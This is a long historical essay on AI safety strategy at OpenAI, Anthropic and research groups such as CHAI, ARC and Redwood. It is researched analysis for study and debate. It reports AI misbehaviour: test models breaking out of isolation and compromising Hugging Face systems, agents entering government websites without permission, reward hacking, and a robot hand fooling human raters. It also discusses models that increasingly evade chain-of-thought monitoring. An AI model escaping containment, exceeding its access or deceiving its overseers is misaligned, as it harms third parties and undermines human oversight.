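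The clause left OpenAI to judge whether a rival was careful enough and close enough, and judging closeness required the kind of forecast on which experts differ by decades. The clause also works best with only two leading projects, because if there are five and one drops out to help another, four are still racing.

By 2026 Anthropic looked like a candidate for OpenAI's help. Its founders had put safety at the center of the company, and *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) judged that it was winning the AI race. OpenAI kept competing. In April, Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI's new statement of principles left out the commitment to help such a project, although the Charter page still carried it in June. Altman also wrote in April that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things". He proposed sharing the technology so widely that nobody holds the ring.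 Under the Charter's clause, OpenAI would instead have helped a single project reach AGI first.

### The price of staying at the front

OpenAI says that in early 2017 its leaders began calculating how much computation AGI might take and concluded that they would need billions of dollars a year, far more than they thought a nonprofit could raise. Elon Musk, then co-chair, wanted to merge OpenAI with Tesla or take full control, and left the board in February 2018. OpenAI published this account in 2024, while Musk was suing it, so it had a motive to stress that he had also seen the need for a for-profit company.

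Other evidence supports OpenAI's account of computing power. In *An Alien Mind*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), also dates the change to around 2017, when several research projects kept improving as OpenAI scaled them up. He recalls that the staff saw much more computation as "the only way for us to be at the frontier" and to influence the effects of AGI. OpenAI (2019) gave the same reason when it announced OpenAI LP in March 2019, writing that it had "decided to scale much faster than we'd planned" and needed billions of dollars for computers and staff.

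OpenAI designed the new company to raise money from investors without giving them control. The first investors' returns were capped at 100 times their investment, and anything above that belonged to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board governed the company. Only a minority of board members could hold a financial stake in it, and those members could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors agreed in writing that the Charter came first, even if they lost money. OpenAI also repeated that it would merge with a value-aligned organization to avoid a race, even if investors then received nothing.

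OpenAI wrote in 2019 that it would focus on technology, not commercial products, and hoped to work out how to earn a return only after it had created safe AGI. It started selling access to GPT-3 in 2020, after its need for capital had grown quickly. In July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, as much as all the pledges of 2015 combined. That October, Altman said that OpenAI would probably need more capital than any nonprofit had ever raised, according to Fortune (2019).

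GPT-2 was an early test of whether OpenAI could hold back a model alone. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full model, fearing that people would use it to produce spam and false news, and released a version about a twelfth of the size. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. The staged release gave OpenAI nine months to watch for misuse, but it did not stop others from building the same kind of model in that time. In August two recent graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own copy of the full-size model, which they had trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing.

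### A four-year deadline for alignment

OpenAI published *Planning for AGI and beyond* in February 2023, three months after it released ChatGPT. The company argued that releasing gradually stronger models would give the public and governments time to adapt, and would let it learn from mistakes while the stakes were low. It expected to become more cautious as its systems approached AGI. It also thought leading developers might have to coordinate a slowdown at critical points and limit how fast they increased the computation used for training. The profit cap, the nonprofit's control and the Charter's clause on assisting a rival were supposed to keep OpenAI's incentives right.

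This plan postponed most of its caution. Astral Codex Ten compared it to ExxonMobil promising to do everything environmentalists ask once climate change becomes a real threat. The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, which was already doing safety research. But anyone relying on the promise had to trust that OpenAI would find it easier to slow down later than in 2023, even with larger investors and stronger rivals.

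That July, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike that would try to solve the alignment of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, within four years. Leike gave mid-2027 as the target date in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). The announcement said superintelligence could arrive within the decade, and the four-year schedule would end before the decade did.

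The team wanted to build an AI roughly as good at alignment research as a person, then run it on vast amounts of computing power to align stronger systems. To train this AI on tasks that people can't easily grade, the team hoped to have AI systems help evaluate other AI systems. It would search the trained model for bad behavior and worrying patterns in its internal workings. Finally, the team would deliberately train misaligned models and check that its methods caught them.

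OpenAI promised the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The wording was ambiguous, but under any reading the promised amount would have become a smaller share of OpenAI's compute. Suppose OpenAI could use 100 units of computation a year in mid-2023 and tripled that every year. In the fourth year it would have 2,700 units. A promise of 20 units a year would then be 0.7% of the total, and a promise of 20 units spread over four years, or 5 a year, would be about 0.2%.

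*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that the team never received close to that share and that OpenAI's leaders routinely refused its requests for extra chips. The article's sources were half a dozen anonymous people familiar with the team's work, and OpenAI did not comment, but Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people ten months into its planned four years.

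Competition for chips was only one cause of the team's shortage of computing power. Sutskever had voted to fire Altman in November 2023 and never returned to work after Altman was reinstated. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after that, because the team had lost the one person with enough standing to argue for more computing power. Another said the shortage had existed from the start. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied to Leike that safety work had to keep up with each new model. They emphasized testing the models then in development much more than theories about how to make later ones safe.

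### How the 2019 safeguards came apart

Altman's firing was also the main test of the nonprofit board's power over the company. It was an imperfect test, because the board's stated complaint was that Altman had not been consistently candid with it, not that the company should slow down. The staff rebelled, Altman returned within days, and several of the directors who had removed him left the board. The board had the legal authority to overrule the company's leaders, but it could not use that authority effectively when employees were ready to leave.

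In OpenAI's two funding rounds before May 2025, investors reportedly obtained the right to take back tens of billions of dollars if the company did not end the nonprofit's control by certain deadlines. That month, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all, but it gave up the profit cap. Altman said the cap "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort". When the restructuring finished in October 2025, the business became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit kept about a quarter of the shares. OpenAI added a note to its 2023 plan warning readers that its description of the company's structure was out of date.

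Some critics also point to the mission statement. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reported that OpenAI had removed the word "safely" as it restructured. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, traced the deletion to 2024, when OpenAI shortened the statement from several sentences to one. The deletion is weak evidence that OpenAI changed its view of safety, because the remaining sentence closely matches the mission in the 2018 Charter, which didn't contain "safely" either. The loss of the profit cap matters more, because the cap had limited how much investors could gain from winning a race.

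### Anthropic's plan for easy, medium and hard cases

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI around the end of 2020. Dario Amodei had led the research behind GPT-2 and GPT-3. In a 2023 interview with *Fortune*, he recalled a group inside OpenAI that strongly believed that models would keep improving with more computation, and that scaling them up was not enough without work on alignment. He has denied that they left over the Microsoft deal, and told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that it was more productive to pursue their own vision with people they trusted than to argue with someone else's. These are later recollections by an interested party, but they suggest that the founders left because they expected scaling to work and so thought it urgent for developers to handle it well.

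Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls Anthropic's strategy a "Race to the Top". He argues that if a careful developer succeeds commercially, others will copy its practices to compete for staff and customers. He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. After a few had done so, he says, the other companies almost always became much more interested in adopting the practice. He also acknowledges that being ahead gives a company more influence over the others but speeds up the whole field.

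In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic argued that it needed to be near the front of AI development because some safety problems might appear only in systems close to human ability. Researchers who worked only on small models might miss them. Anthropic did not know how hard alignment would be, so it planned for a range of possibilities.

| If alignment is | What would make AI safe | What Anthropic would do |
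|---|---|---|
| Easy | Mostly methods that already exist, such as training on human feedback | Turn to misuse and AI's wider effects on society |
| Medium | A large scientific and engineering effort | Find the methods and help others use them |
| Hard | No method that people could find in time | Gather the evidence, sound the alarm and push to stop development |

Anthropic's plan protected better than MIRI's or OpenAI's against being wrong about how hard it would be to make AI safe, because its safety experiments could also reveal the difficulty. It protected less well against AI arriving early, because distinguishing a medium case from a hard one takes time, and the most informative experiments may need models that are already dangerous. In the hard case, Anthropic would also have to persuade the world to stop building AI while relying on AI sales to fund its research.

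Anthropic held back a model once, at the start. It had trained a first version of Claude by the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. ChatGPT came out that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March, saying that the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed. Holding Claude back meant that OpenAI started the commercial race in chatbots instead of Anthropic, and it probably delayed the race by less than a year.

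### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI stopped some of its training for safety reasons after an unreleased model reached outside systems during internal cybersecurity tests. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning while it tightened its controls. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that it also moved resources to safety. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes one such failure, in which models that the company was testing with reduced safeguards broke out of their isolation. They compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had instructed them to target it.

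OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It had also disclosed that agents had entered government websites without permission. On 28 September it delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at finishing tasks. OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

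OpenAI's leaders were thus free to stop, at least briefly, while rivals kept going. METR's time horizons double about every 110 days, so an eleven-day pause sets a developer back by roughly a tenth of a doubling. Both pauses also came after failures. Safety may not have been the only consideration in September. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, noted that OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company in that position gives up less by pausing a training run, though OpenAI did not give the shortage as a reason.

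Since then OpenAI has tried to set conditions in advance. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document the risks before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this standard an "aspirational north star" because each new level of ability brings behavior that is hard to predict. By November it had introduced safety cases and required one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* also describes a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and training without a live internet connection.

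### Amodei's proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

In June 2026 Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared political institutions to Treebeard, the slow tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings*. By September he also wanted AI to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, and that work on preventing risks needed time to catch up. He still rejected a general pause, because authoritarian states might build AI first and because he thought safe development was possible. In November he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that safe development was not possible.

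Amodei's November essay outlined a law for frontier developers. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. It would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. A developer with a much stronger new model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Even if building a model took no time, the wait would limit a developer to four to six generations a year. The rule would therefore have little effect at today's pace of development, but it would greatly slow a company whose AI could design a successor within days.

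*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described a "chilly reception" for these ideas outside Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", which means that an industry shapes the rules to protect itself from competition (*AI leaders beg*, Axios, December 2026). Karpf agreed that commercial racing was dangerous and that regulation could change it, but he didn't think an AI company should decide the pace. Anthropic was in the lead, had been profitable for two quarters and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

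The charge is partly plausible, because large companies can afford evaluators and risk reports more easily than new entrants can. Anthropic already has outside evaluators on its premises, so a law requiring them would mainly add to its rivals' costs. The speed limit is harder to explain as self-interest, because it applies to a developer with a much stronger model, usually the leader, and gives the others time to catch up. Congress could remove much of the suspicion by having people with no stake in the companies set the thresholds. Amodei's motives, commercial or not, have little bearing on whether a 90-day wait would make AI safer.

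OpenAI has likewise promised to advocate international approaches to deciding when to slow or stop development, even if that slows its own models' progress. Altman discussed a voluntary pause with rival companies at a staff meeting in September, but agreement among competitors looked difficult. OpenAI's policy paper on cybersecurity calls for collective action by developers, with government backing, but defers detailed proposals on pacing.

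### Whether leading was worth it

One interpretation is that the plan failed because of the cost of computing power and the competition to pay for it. OpenAI needed investors to stay at the frontier, and it gradually gave up the arrangements that would have let it act against their interests. The same reasoning now applies to self-improving AI. Pachocki writes that OpenAI is directing its research toward it because "it is the only way to remain at the frontier", and he describes the 2017 decision on computing power in nearly the same words. Yet he adds that greatly accelerating such research may not be what the field should do collectively, and that no developer has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer. A developer that must do whatever keeps it at the frontier has little freedom to slow down, even if its leaders are worried.

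Defenders of the plan answer that developing leading models gave the companies influence and let them do research that nobody else could have done. Their best example is chain-of-thought monitoring, which means checking a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions. If developers reward a reasoning model only for its results, training does not directly push it to keep bad intentions out of that reasoning. OpenAI hid the reasoning of its first such model from users, mainly to avoid pressure to clean it up, but also to stop rivals from copying it. Only the developer that trains a model can make such a choice. The benefit may be temporary, because Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely on this monitoring less and less as models improve. Models now do more without written reasoning and are better at controlling what they write.

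The companies' influence is harder to judge, because it depends on how fast AI would have advanced without them. Training on human feedback was an advance in alignment, but it also helped turn GPT-3 into ChatGPT, which set off much of the race that both companies now want to slow. The extra safety research probably outweighs the lost time if Google would have released something similar within a year or two anyway, but probably not if OpenAI brought the race forward by five years. There isn't enough evidence to determine which is true. The evidence about the freedom to slow down is much clearer. Both companies gained a little of it, and both now want outside help to get more.

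### Whether safety-minded staff should leave

Some employees have decided they can do more good elsewhere. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (September 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that month, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, but judged current models low-risk. *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, October 2026) reports that David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when necessary.

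On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, one of OpenAI's advisers at its launch, published an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Amodei's account of recruitment gives this advice some support. If companies change their practices when candidates explain why they turned down a job, they should also notice when employees explain why they quit. That requires people to speak freely, which former OpenAI employees long could not do. Until May 2024 OpenAI threatened in its exit agreements to take back the shares of anyone who criticized it. Altman said that OpenAI had never enforced the clause and would change it, but the silence of people who left before then is poor evidence that they were satisfied.

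The end of OpenAI's Superalignment team is a reason for safety researchers to stay at the lab. By most accounts, the team's access to chips got worse after Sutskever stopped coming to work, so one well-placed person had made a difference. Such influence is also fragile, since a dispute over something else ended it. Leaving doesn't necessarily take talent away from the race. The people who left OpenAI in 2020 founded Anthropic, its strongest competitor, and Leike joined them within weeks of resigning.

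A company may replace a single researcher who leaves with someone less worried about the risks. If many left together, OpenAI would have trouble producing the safety cases it now wants before it continues a training run. Its leaders would then have to stop training or lower the standard, and anyone deciding whether to resign has to guess which they would choose.

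## Research groups that moved their work onto language models

OpenAI and Anthropic could study advanced AI by building it, but most other safety researchers had to guess what it would look like. In 2016 many pictured an agent that learns by trial and error, and few pictured a program that predicts text. Research on the wrong kind of system might prove worthless, which was a reason to wait until developers settled on a design.

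### Whether to wait for the design

Baum (2016) described a group of AI experts who dismissed fears of superintelligent computers as speculative and premature. Karnofsky worried more narrowly that AI methods would change too much for early technical work to matter, but by 2016 he gave this concern less weight.

In November 2016, Paul Christiano, who soon joined OpenAI and later founded ARC, made a more detailed case against waiting. He asked researchers to plan for "prosaic" AGI, which is AGI built from known methods without any new idea about how intelligence works, and he put its probability above 10%. He argued that if AGI came this way, researchers could already see most of what they would need to know about it.

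Christiano also calculated a limit on how much waiting could help. If every possible design needs its own safety method, and the most likely design has a one in four chance of being used, then work on that design now has a one in four chance of being useful. An hour of work after the design is known is therefore worth at most four hours now. In general, knowing the design speeds up the work by a factor of at most 1/p, where p is the probability of the most likely design. Waiting also uses up time, and Christiano thought the existing alignment proposals were research projects that could take unpredictably long to finish.

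Some researchers, especially at MIRI, doubted that anyone could align prosaic AGI without understanding intelligence much more deeply. Christiano replied that nobody had a rigorous argument for this, and that if it was true, people needed to find out early, because only coordination among developers could then prevent a catastrophe. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, based on a 2016 talk, nevertheless presented a research agenda for the possibility that AGI would share many qualities with the systems of the time.

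Weeks after GPT-3 came out, Critch and Krueger (2020) assessed 29 research directions using a concept they called prepotence, roughly an AI technology's capacity to transform the world as much as humanity has, without humanity being able to stop it. They were trying to depend less on any one AI design, and this concept would still apply if AI methods changed. But researchers can't run experiments on a system defined only by its effects, so the approach was better for choosing topics than for testing solutions.

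### Five problems for a cleaning robot

The best-known attempt to start work early was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which listed problems that researchers could study on the systems of the time. It illustrated them with an imaginary robot that cleans offices.

| Problem | What the robot might do | What has gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Knock over a vase that is in its way | The objective leaves out something people care about |
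| Reward hacking | Switch off its vision so that it sees no mess | The objective can be met by cheating |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away someone's phone because it can't ask about every object | The right objective is too expensive to check often |
| Safe exploration | Put a wet mop in an electrical outlet to see what happens | The robot does harm while learning |
| Distributional shift | Clean a factory the way it learned to clean an office | The robot's training doesn't fit its surroundings |

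Christiano co-wrote the paper with five others. In Conn's *Transcript* (2016), an interview for the Future of Life Institute, Amodei said he had found Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's warnings thought-provoking. But he thought machine learning researchers should stick for now to the kinds of systems that already existed, because doing so would better prepare them for later ones.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" focused on reinforcement learning agents and systems that learn from labeled examples. Amodei and colleagues expected agents to become more autonomous and work in more complex environments, which would make side effects more common and reward hacking more dangerous. They thought systems that only make recommendations to people usually had less potential for harm. They expected similar problems to arise in other possible kinds of AI.

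The problems on the list seem more urgent now than they did in 2021, when language models mostly answered prompts. Models have since become agents, and OpenAI's agents have broken out of their test environments.

### Learning from human feedback

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) proposed an approach to scalable oversight that soon became a practical method. An agent would see its true reward on only a small share of its attempts and learn to predict it on the rest. The paper suggested trying this on Atari games and noted that it would probably be useful for reinforcement learning "independent of its relevance to safety".

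In 2017 Christiano and other researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind tried a version in which people compared short video clips of an agent's behavior. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes three processes that run alongside one another: the agent acts and improves by ordinary reinforcement learning, people choose between pairs of clips, and the system adjusts its estimate of the reward to fit their choices. If the estimated rewards in clips A and B add up to R_A and R_B, the model's probability that a person prefers A is

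P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R_A − R_B))

Equal totals give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 1 for clip A gives 73%. Training adjusts the estimates until these probabilities match people's choices as well as possible. Without anyone writing a formula for a good backflip, a simulated robot learned to do one from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time.

The same experiments also showed that people could mistakenly reward behavior that only looked right. In one task, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to hover between the object and the camera so that it appeared to be holding it.

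OpenAI's researchers first applied the method to language models in 2019, on tasks such as continuing a text in a given style and writing summaries. In 2022 they used it to make GPT-3 follow instructions. They first trained the model on answers that people had written, and then on people's rankings of its answers. Evaluators preferred a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in much the same way.

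Safety researchers disagree about whether this was a success for their field. Christiano defended the work in early 2023, arguing that human feedback was the simplest way to train a model toward a goal that people can recognize but can't write down, and that more ambitious kinds of oversight depended on getting it to work first. He acknowledged it had sped up AI somewhat, but thought other developers would soon have found the same method or a substitute. Critics replied that safety researchers had removed one of the main obstacles to selling language models, and that the resulting investment left less time for harder problems.

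Both sides have a point, because a method that makes a model do what its users want also makes the model easier to sell. The critics' case is stronger if human feedback does little for more capable systems. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) argues that human feedback has lasting flaws: it can reward models for deceiving raters, and training a model to give highly rated single answers discourages it from asking what the user meant.

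### The Center for Human-Compatible AI

Laidlaw and his colleagues work mostly at Berkeley, where the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) had been developing an alternative since 2016. CHAI's director, Stuart Russell, summarized the program in slides published by the Future of Life Institute (2017) as "three simple ideas": a robot's only objective should be to realize human values, it should be uncertain at first about what those values are, and its best source of information about them is human behavior. The uncertainty matters partly because a machine that is uncertain about its goal has a reason to let people switch it off.

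*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) made these ideas precise in a model now called an assistance game. A person and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the person knows what the reward depends on. This gives the person a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, without anyone programming either behavior.

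One of their examples shows why a robot shouldn't assume that people always act efficiently. A person makes two items, and then a robot makes many more. Each item is either a paperclip, worth θ to the person, or a staple, worth 1 − θ. The robot can make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Every value of θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely beforehand, and the true value is 0.51, so the person barely prefers paperclips.

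- If the person makes two paperclips, they are worth 1.02. The robot infers only that θ is above 0.5, estimates it at 0.75 and makes 90 paperclips, which are worth 45.9.
- If the person makes one of each, they are worth 1. The robot infers that the person values both about equally and makes 50 of each, which are worth 50.

The person gives up 0.02 and gains 4.1 by choosing the more informative action. A robot that expects people to teach this way can learn more from what they do.

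These games were hard to scale because, to find the best strategies, a computer has to consider everything the person might want and how each action would change the robot's beliefs. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the complexity of this computation by an exponential factor, but games in this line of research still had fewer than 20 possible goals when Laidlaw and colleagues began their work.

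CHAI continued this program after GPT-3 appeared. Russell's *Progress Report* (2023), which covers the year ChatGPT came out, still lists assistance games first among its research areas, followed by recommender systems, robustness, cooperation among agents and effects on society. Only a few of the papers it lists are about language models. Russell objected that nobody designs such models in the traditional sense or knows the principles they work on, and he still wanted systems that people could prove safe.

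CHAI's researchers supported that objection by beating superhuman Go programs with a simple strategy that no person would fall for. The center also spent more time on regulation, and Russell met with officials in several countries. Longterm Wiki, summarizing the center's news page, lists later projects on reducing flattery by language models and on teaching AI agents when to ask for help. CHAI thus moved some of its work onto language models but kept looking for a different foundation.

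### Ought, ARC and Redwood Research

Three other groups worked on weaknesses of human feedback that Christiano had written about. People giving feedback may be unable to judge difficult work, may not see what information a model has, and may never encounter its rarest failures.

Ought, a nonprofit founded by Andreas Stuhlmüller, worked on the first weakness. Christiano had proposed that many limited helpers could together answer questions too hard for any one of them. From about 2018, Ought tested this idea with human participants, who split a hard question into smaller ones and passed them to others. Each helper had a few minutes and saw only part of the problem. If this worked for most questions, people could supervise a very capable AI by checking small steps.

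In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky could not see how many helpers of modest intelligence would produce a powerful understanding unless they were in effect running an AGI program that none of them understood. Christiano replied that misalignment comes from particular optimization pressures. He wanted to start with weak agents free of those pressures, combine them without introducing new ones, and repeat the process.

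Ought's experiments didn't settle the dispute. Coordinating people was slow, and after GPT-3 a language model could do many of the small steps instead. Ought turned to building Elicit, an assistant that helps researchers find papers and extract information from them. Elicit became a separate company in 2023. The assistant gave Ought real users and questions, but finding and summarizing papers is a much easier test than supervising an AI that knows more than its supervisors.

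ARC worked on the second weakness. In December 2021 it published a problem it called eliciting latent knowledge. In ARC's example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security camera will show. A thief might steal the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the camera. The AI's internal calculations may represent the theft even though the camera's picture looks normal. ARC asked how to train the AI to report the theft.

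The obvious method, training the AI on questions that people can answer, would not distinguish an AI that reports what it knows from one that predicts what a person would believe after seeing the video. Their answers differ only when the video fools the person, who then can't supply the correct answer. The robot hand in front of the camera was a simple case of the same problem.

ARC wanted a method that would work even in the worst case, so its researchers rejected any proposal for which they could imagine a plausible failure. In early 2022 it ran a contest that drew 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, but no entry solved the problem. ARC then moved toward mathematical ways of explaining a neural network's behavior. *Have we already lost?* (2026) lists this work among several ambitious research programs that continue but have not "paid off in a massive way".

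Redwood Research worked on the third weakness. In its first major project, published in 2022, a language model continued short stories, and any continuation in which someone got hurt stood in for a catastrophe. A second model, the classifier, rejected continuations it rated as likely to describe an injury. Redwood hired people to write examples that the classifier would miss, gave them software that suggested wording changes, and trained the classifier on the examples they found.

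Even before adversarial training, a strict rejection threshold cut the share of injurious continuations on ordinary stories from about 2.4% to 0.003%. The training made deliberate attacks harder, raising the average time to find a new failure from 13 to 26 minutes with the software and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. But it didn't reduce the rate of failures on ordinary stories, and people could still find serious ones. Redwood's staff had hoped for a classifier with no failures they could detect, and they later said their first account of the project had been too positive. Redwood has since turned to safeguards meant to work even if developers can't trust the model.

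### Which ideas carried over

Human feedback moved easily from simulated robots to language models because it needs only outputs that people can compare. Ideas that need a formal description of the world transferred much less well. *Concrete Problems*, for example, suggested discouraging side effects by penalizing changes to the environment. The paper recognized that the result could depend on how a programmer represented the environment, since a spinning fan might count as constant or constantly changing. Nobody has a satisfactory representation of everything that an agent with internet access could disturb, and such penalties have had little influence on how developers train language models.

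Interest in assistance games has partly revived. Laidlaw and colleagues built one in the video game *Minecraft*, in which an assistant helps a person build a house without seeing the plan, which could be any of more than 10⁴⁰⁰. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced an assistant that did almost nothing, because most blocks it placed early in training were wrong and earned a penalty. The researchers got better results by training the system to predict the plan separately from choosing what to do. With a simulated person, the new assistant built 26% of the house and reduced the person's actions from 245 to 179. Real participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate an expert and 4.0 for a human expert.

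The study did not include a full comparison with human feedback, which is hard to apply to *Minecraft*. Laidlaw and colleagues have only outlined how their approach might train a language model. A second model would play the user, and a third would judge whether the first had completed the user's hidden task. Language models could thus provide the reasonably realistic model of a person that the original program lacked. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) already uses such simulated users to help an agent decide when to ask what someone wants.

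The theory still has serious limits. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) identifies a class of games that a computer can solve exactly, but notes that finding the best strategy during an interaction is generally intractable. *The Specification Trap* (2025) raises the deeper objection that an assistance game can represent uncertainty about which values a person has, but not about whether those values fit into a single consistent scale. Researchers could have raised that objection in 2016, and learning how advanced AI is designed would not have answered it.

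Experimental work gained the most from waiting for capable models. *Big Picture AI Safety* collected interviews with 17 experts in 2023 and early 2024, and nine of them thought the field had relied too much on certain theoretical arguments. Evan Hubinger defended MIRI's early theory, saying there had been no capable general-purpose models to experiment on. He thought the best work was now all empirical, though empirical work had looked much less promising three or four years before. None of the 17 came from MIRI, so the sample probably understates support for theory.

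Groups that had started early were ready when better models arrived. Research on human feedback took five years to progress from teaching a simulated robot to do backflips to training language models to follow instructions, and a group that began only after GPT-3 would have had to repeat much of that work. Christiano's advice to start with known methods has held up well for this kind of research. It is harder to defend for Ought's experiments with people, which would have been much cheaper a few years later.

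Researchers studying language models could still be preparing for the wrong system. Seven of the people interviewed expected the first human-level AI to be roughly a modified language model, while four expected something quite different. Daniel Filan, one of the four, recalled that many people had once expected AGI to look like AlphaGo. He suspected that AGI would differ from language models about as much as language models differ from AlphaGo. Two of the seven favored studying language models even if another design was more likely, because nobody can run experiments on a system that doesn't exist yet.

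## From avoiding publicity to seeking public and government action

Organizations that had stayed out of the news could not catch up as fast as researchers who had studied the wrong kind of AI, because laws and public opinion change slowly. The researchers could switch to language models within a year or two. Before 2018 most safety organizations tried to persuade experts first. They assumed there was time to do this, and many thought publicity would do harm in the meantime.

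### The case against publicity in 2016

Karnofsky explained the danger of publicity in the 2016 essay that made AI a priority for Open Philanthropy. He thought that efforts to publicize AI risk had already contributed to crude and inaccurate media coverage, and that more publicity could push governments into regulating too early or in the wrong way. He expected many AI researchers to oppose such rules, and thought some might become hostile to any discussion of the risks. He believed this hostility would seriously harm safety work, because he considered these researchers the best judges of which technical problems were worth working on.

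In 2016, Karnofsky believed that existing AI systems posed few risks and did significant good, so regulation that slowed them down would mostly reduce the good they did. Regulation might also drive research underground or abroad. He was even wary of paying people to study misuse, since they would have an incentive to attract as much attention to it as possible.

His argument is strongest when combined with his expectation that many people would be intensely aware of the risks once transformative AI was very close. If he was right, an early campaign would gain only some extra years of awareness, while a bad law or a hostile profession could last for decades. A funder that kept quiet could also still decide later to go public, a step it could not undo.

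Karnofsky was still interested in supporting institutions that could publicly analyze whether and when governments should regulate AI, even if they concluded that governments shouldn't do so for the foreseeable future. This would work only if the institutions had usable advice ready by the time the public started paying attention, and governments then had enough time to act on it.

### From a research letter to a call for prohibition

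The Future of Life Institute (FLI) was less wary of the press, but it also began with experts. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from CSER, a risk research center at Cambridge University, dates FLI's first open letter to 11 January 2015. FLI's demands grew considerably over the next ten years.

| Document | What it called for | Prominent signatories | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
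| Research letter, January 2015 | More research on making AI "robust and beneficial" | Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun, the founders of DeepMind, Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang | 11,251 |
| Asilomar principles, 2017 | 23 principles for developing AI | More than 1,000 AI and robotics researchers | 5,720 |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | A pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Musk, Bengio, Stuart Russell, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak | 31,810 |
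| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | A prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it | Hinton, Bengio, former US national security adviser Susan Rice, the broadcaster Steve Bannon, Prince Harry | More than 134,000 |

Almost anyone in the field could sign the first letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). It mentioned "potential pitfalls" but not extinction, and it contained no requests to governments. Its main effect was to show that leading AI researchers took the subject seriously. According to *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015), this agreement among researchers led Musk to commit his $10 million.

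That July, FLI chose 37 research teams to share about $7 million from Musk and Open Philanthropy. Three projects were developing ways for AI to learn what people want by observing them. Others dealt with explaining AI decisions to people, keeping weapons under human control, and the economic effects of AI. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, was as worried as Karnofsky about sensational coverage. He said the real danger of the *Terminator* scenario was that it distracted people from the issues that mattered.

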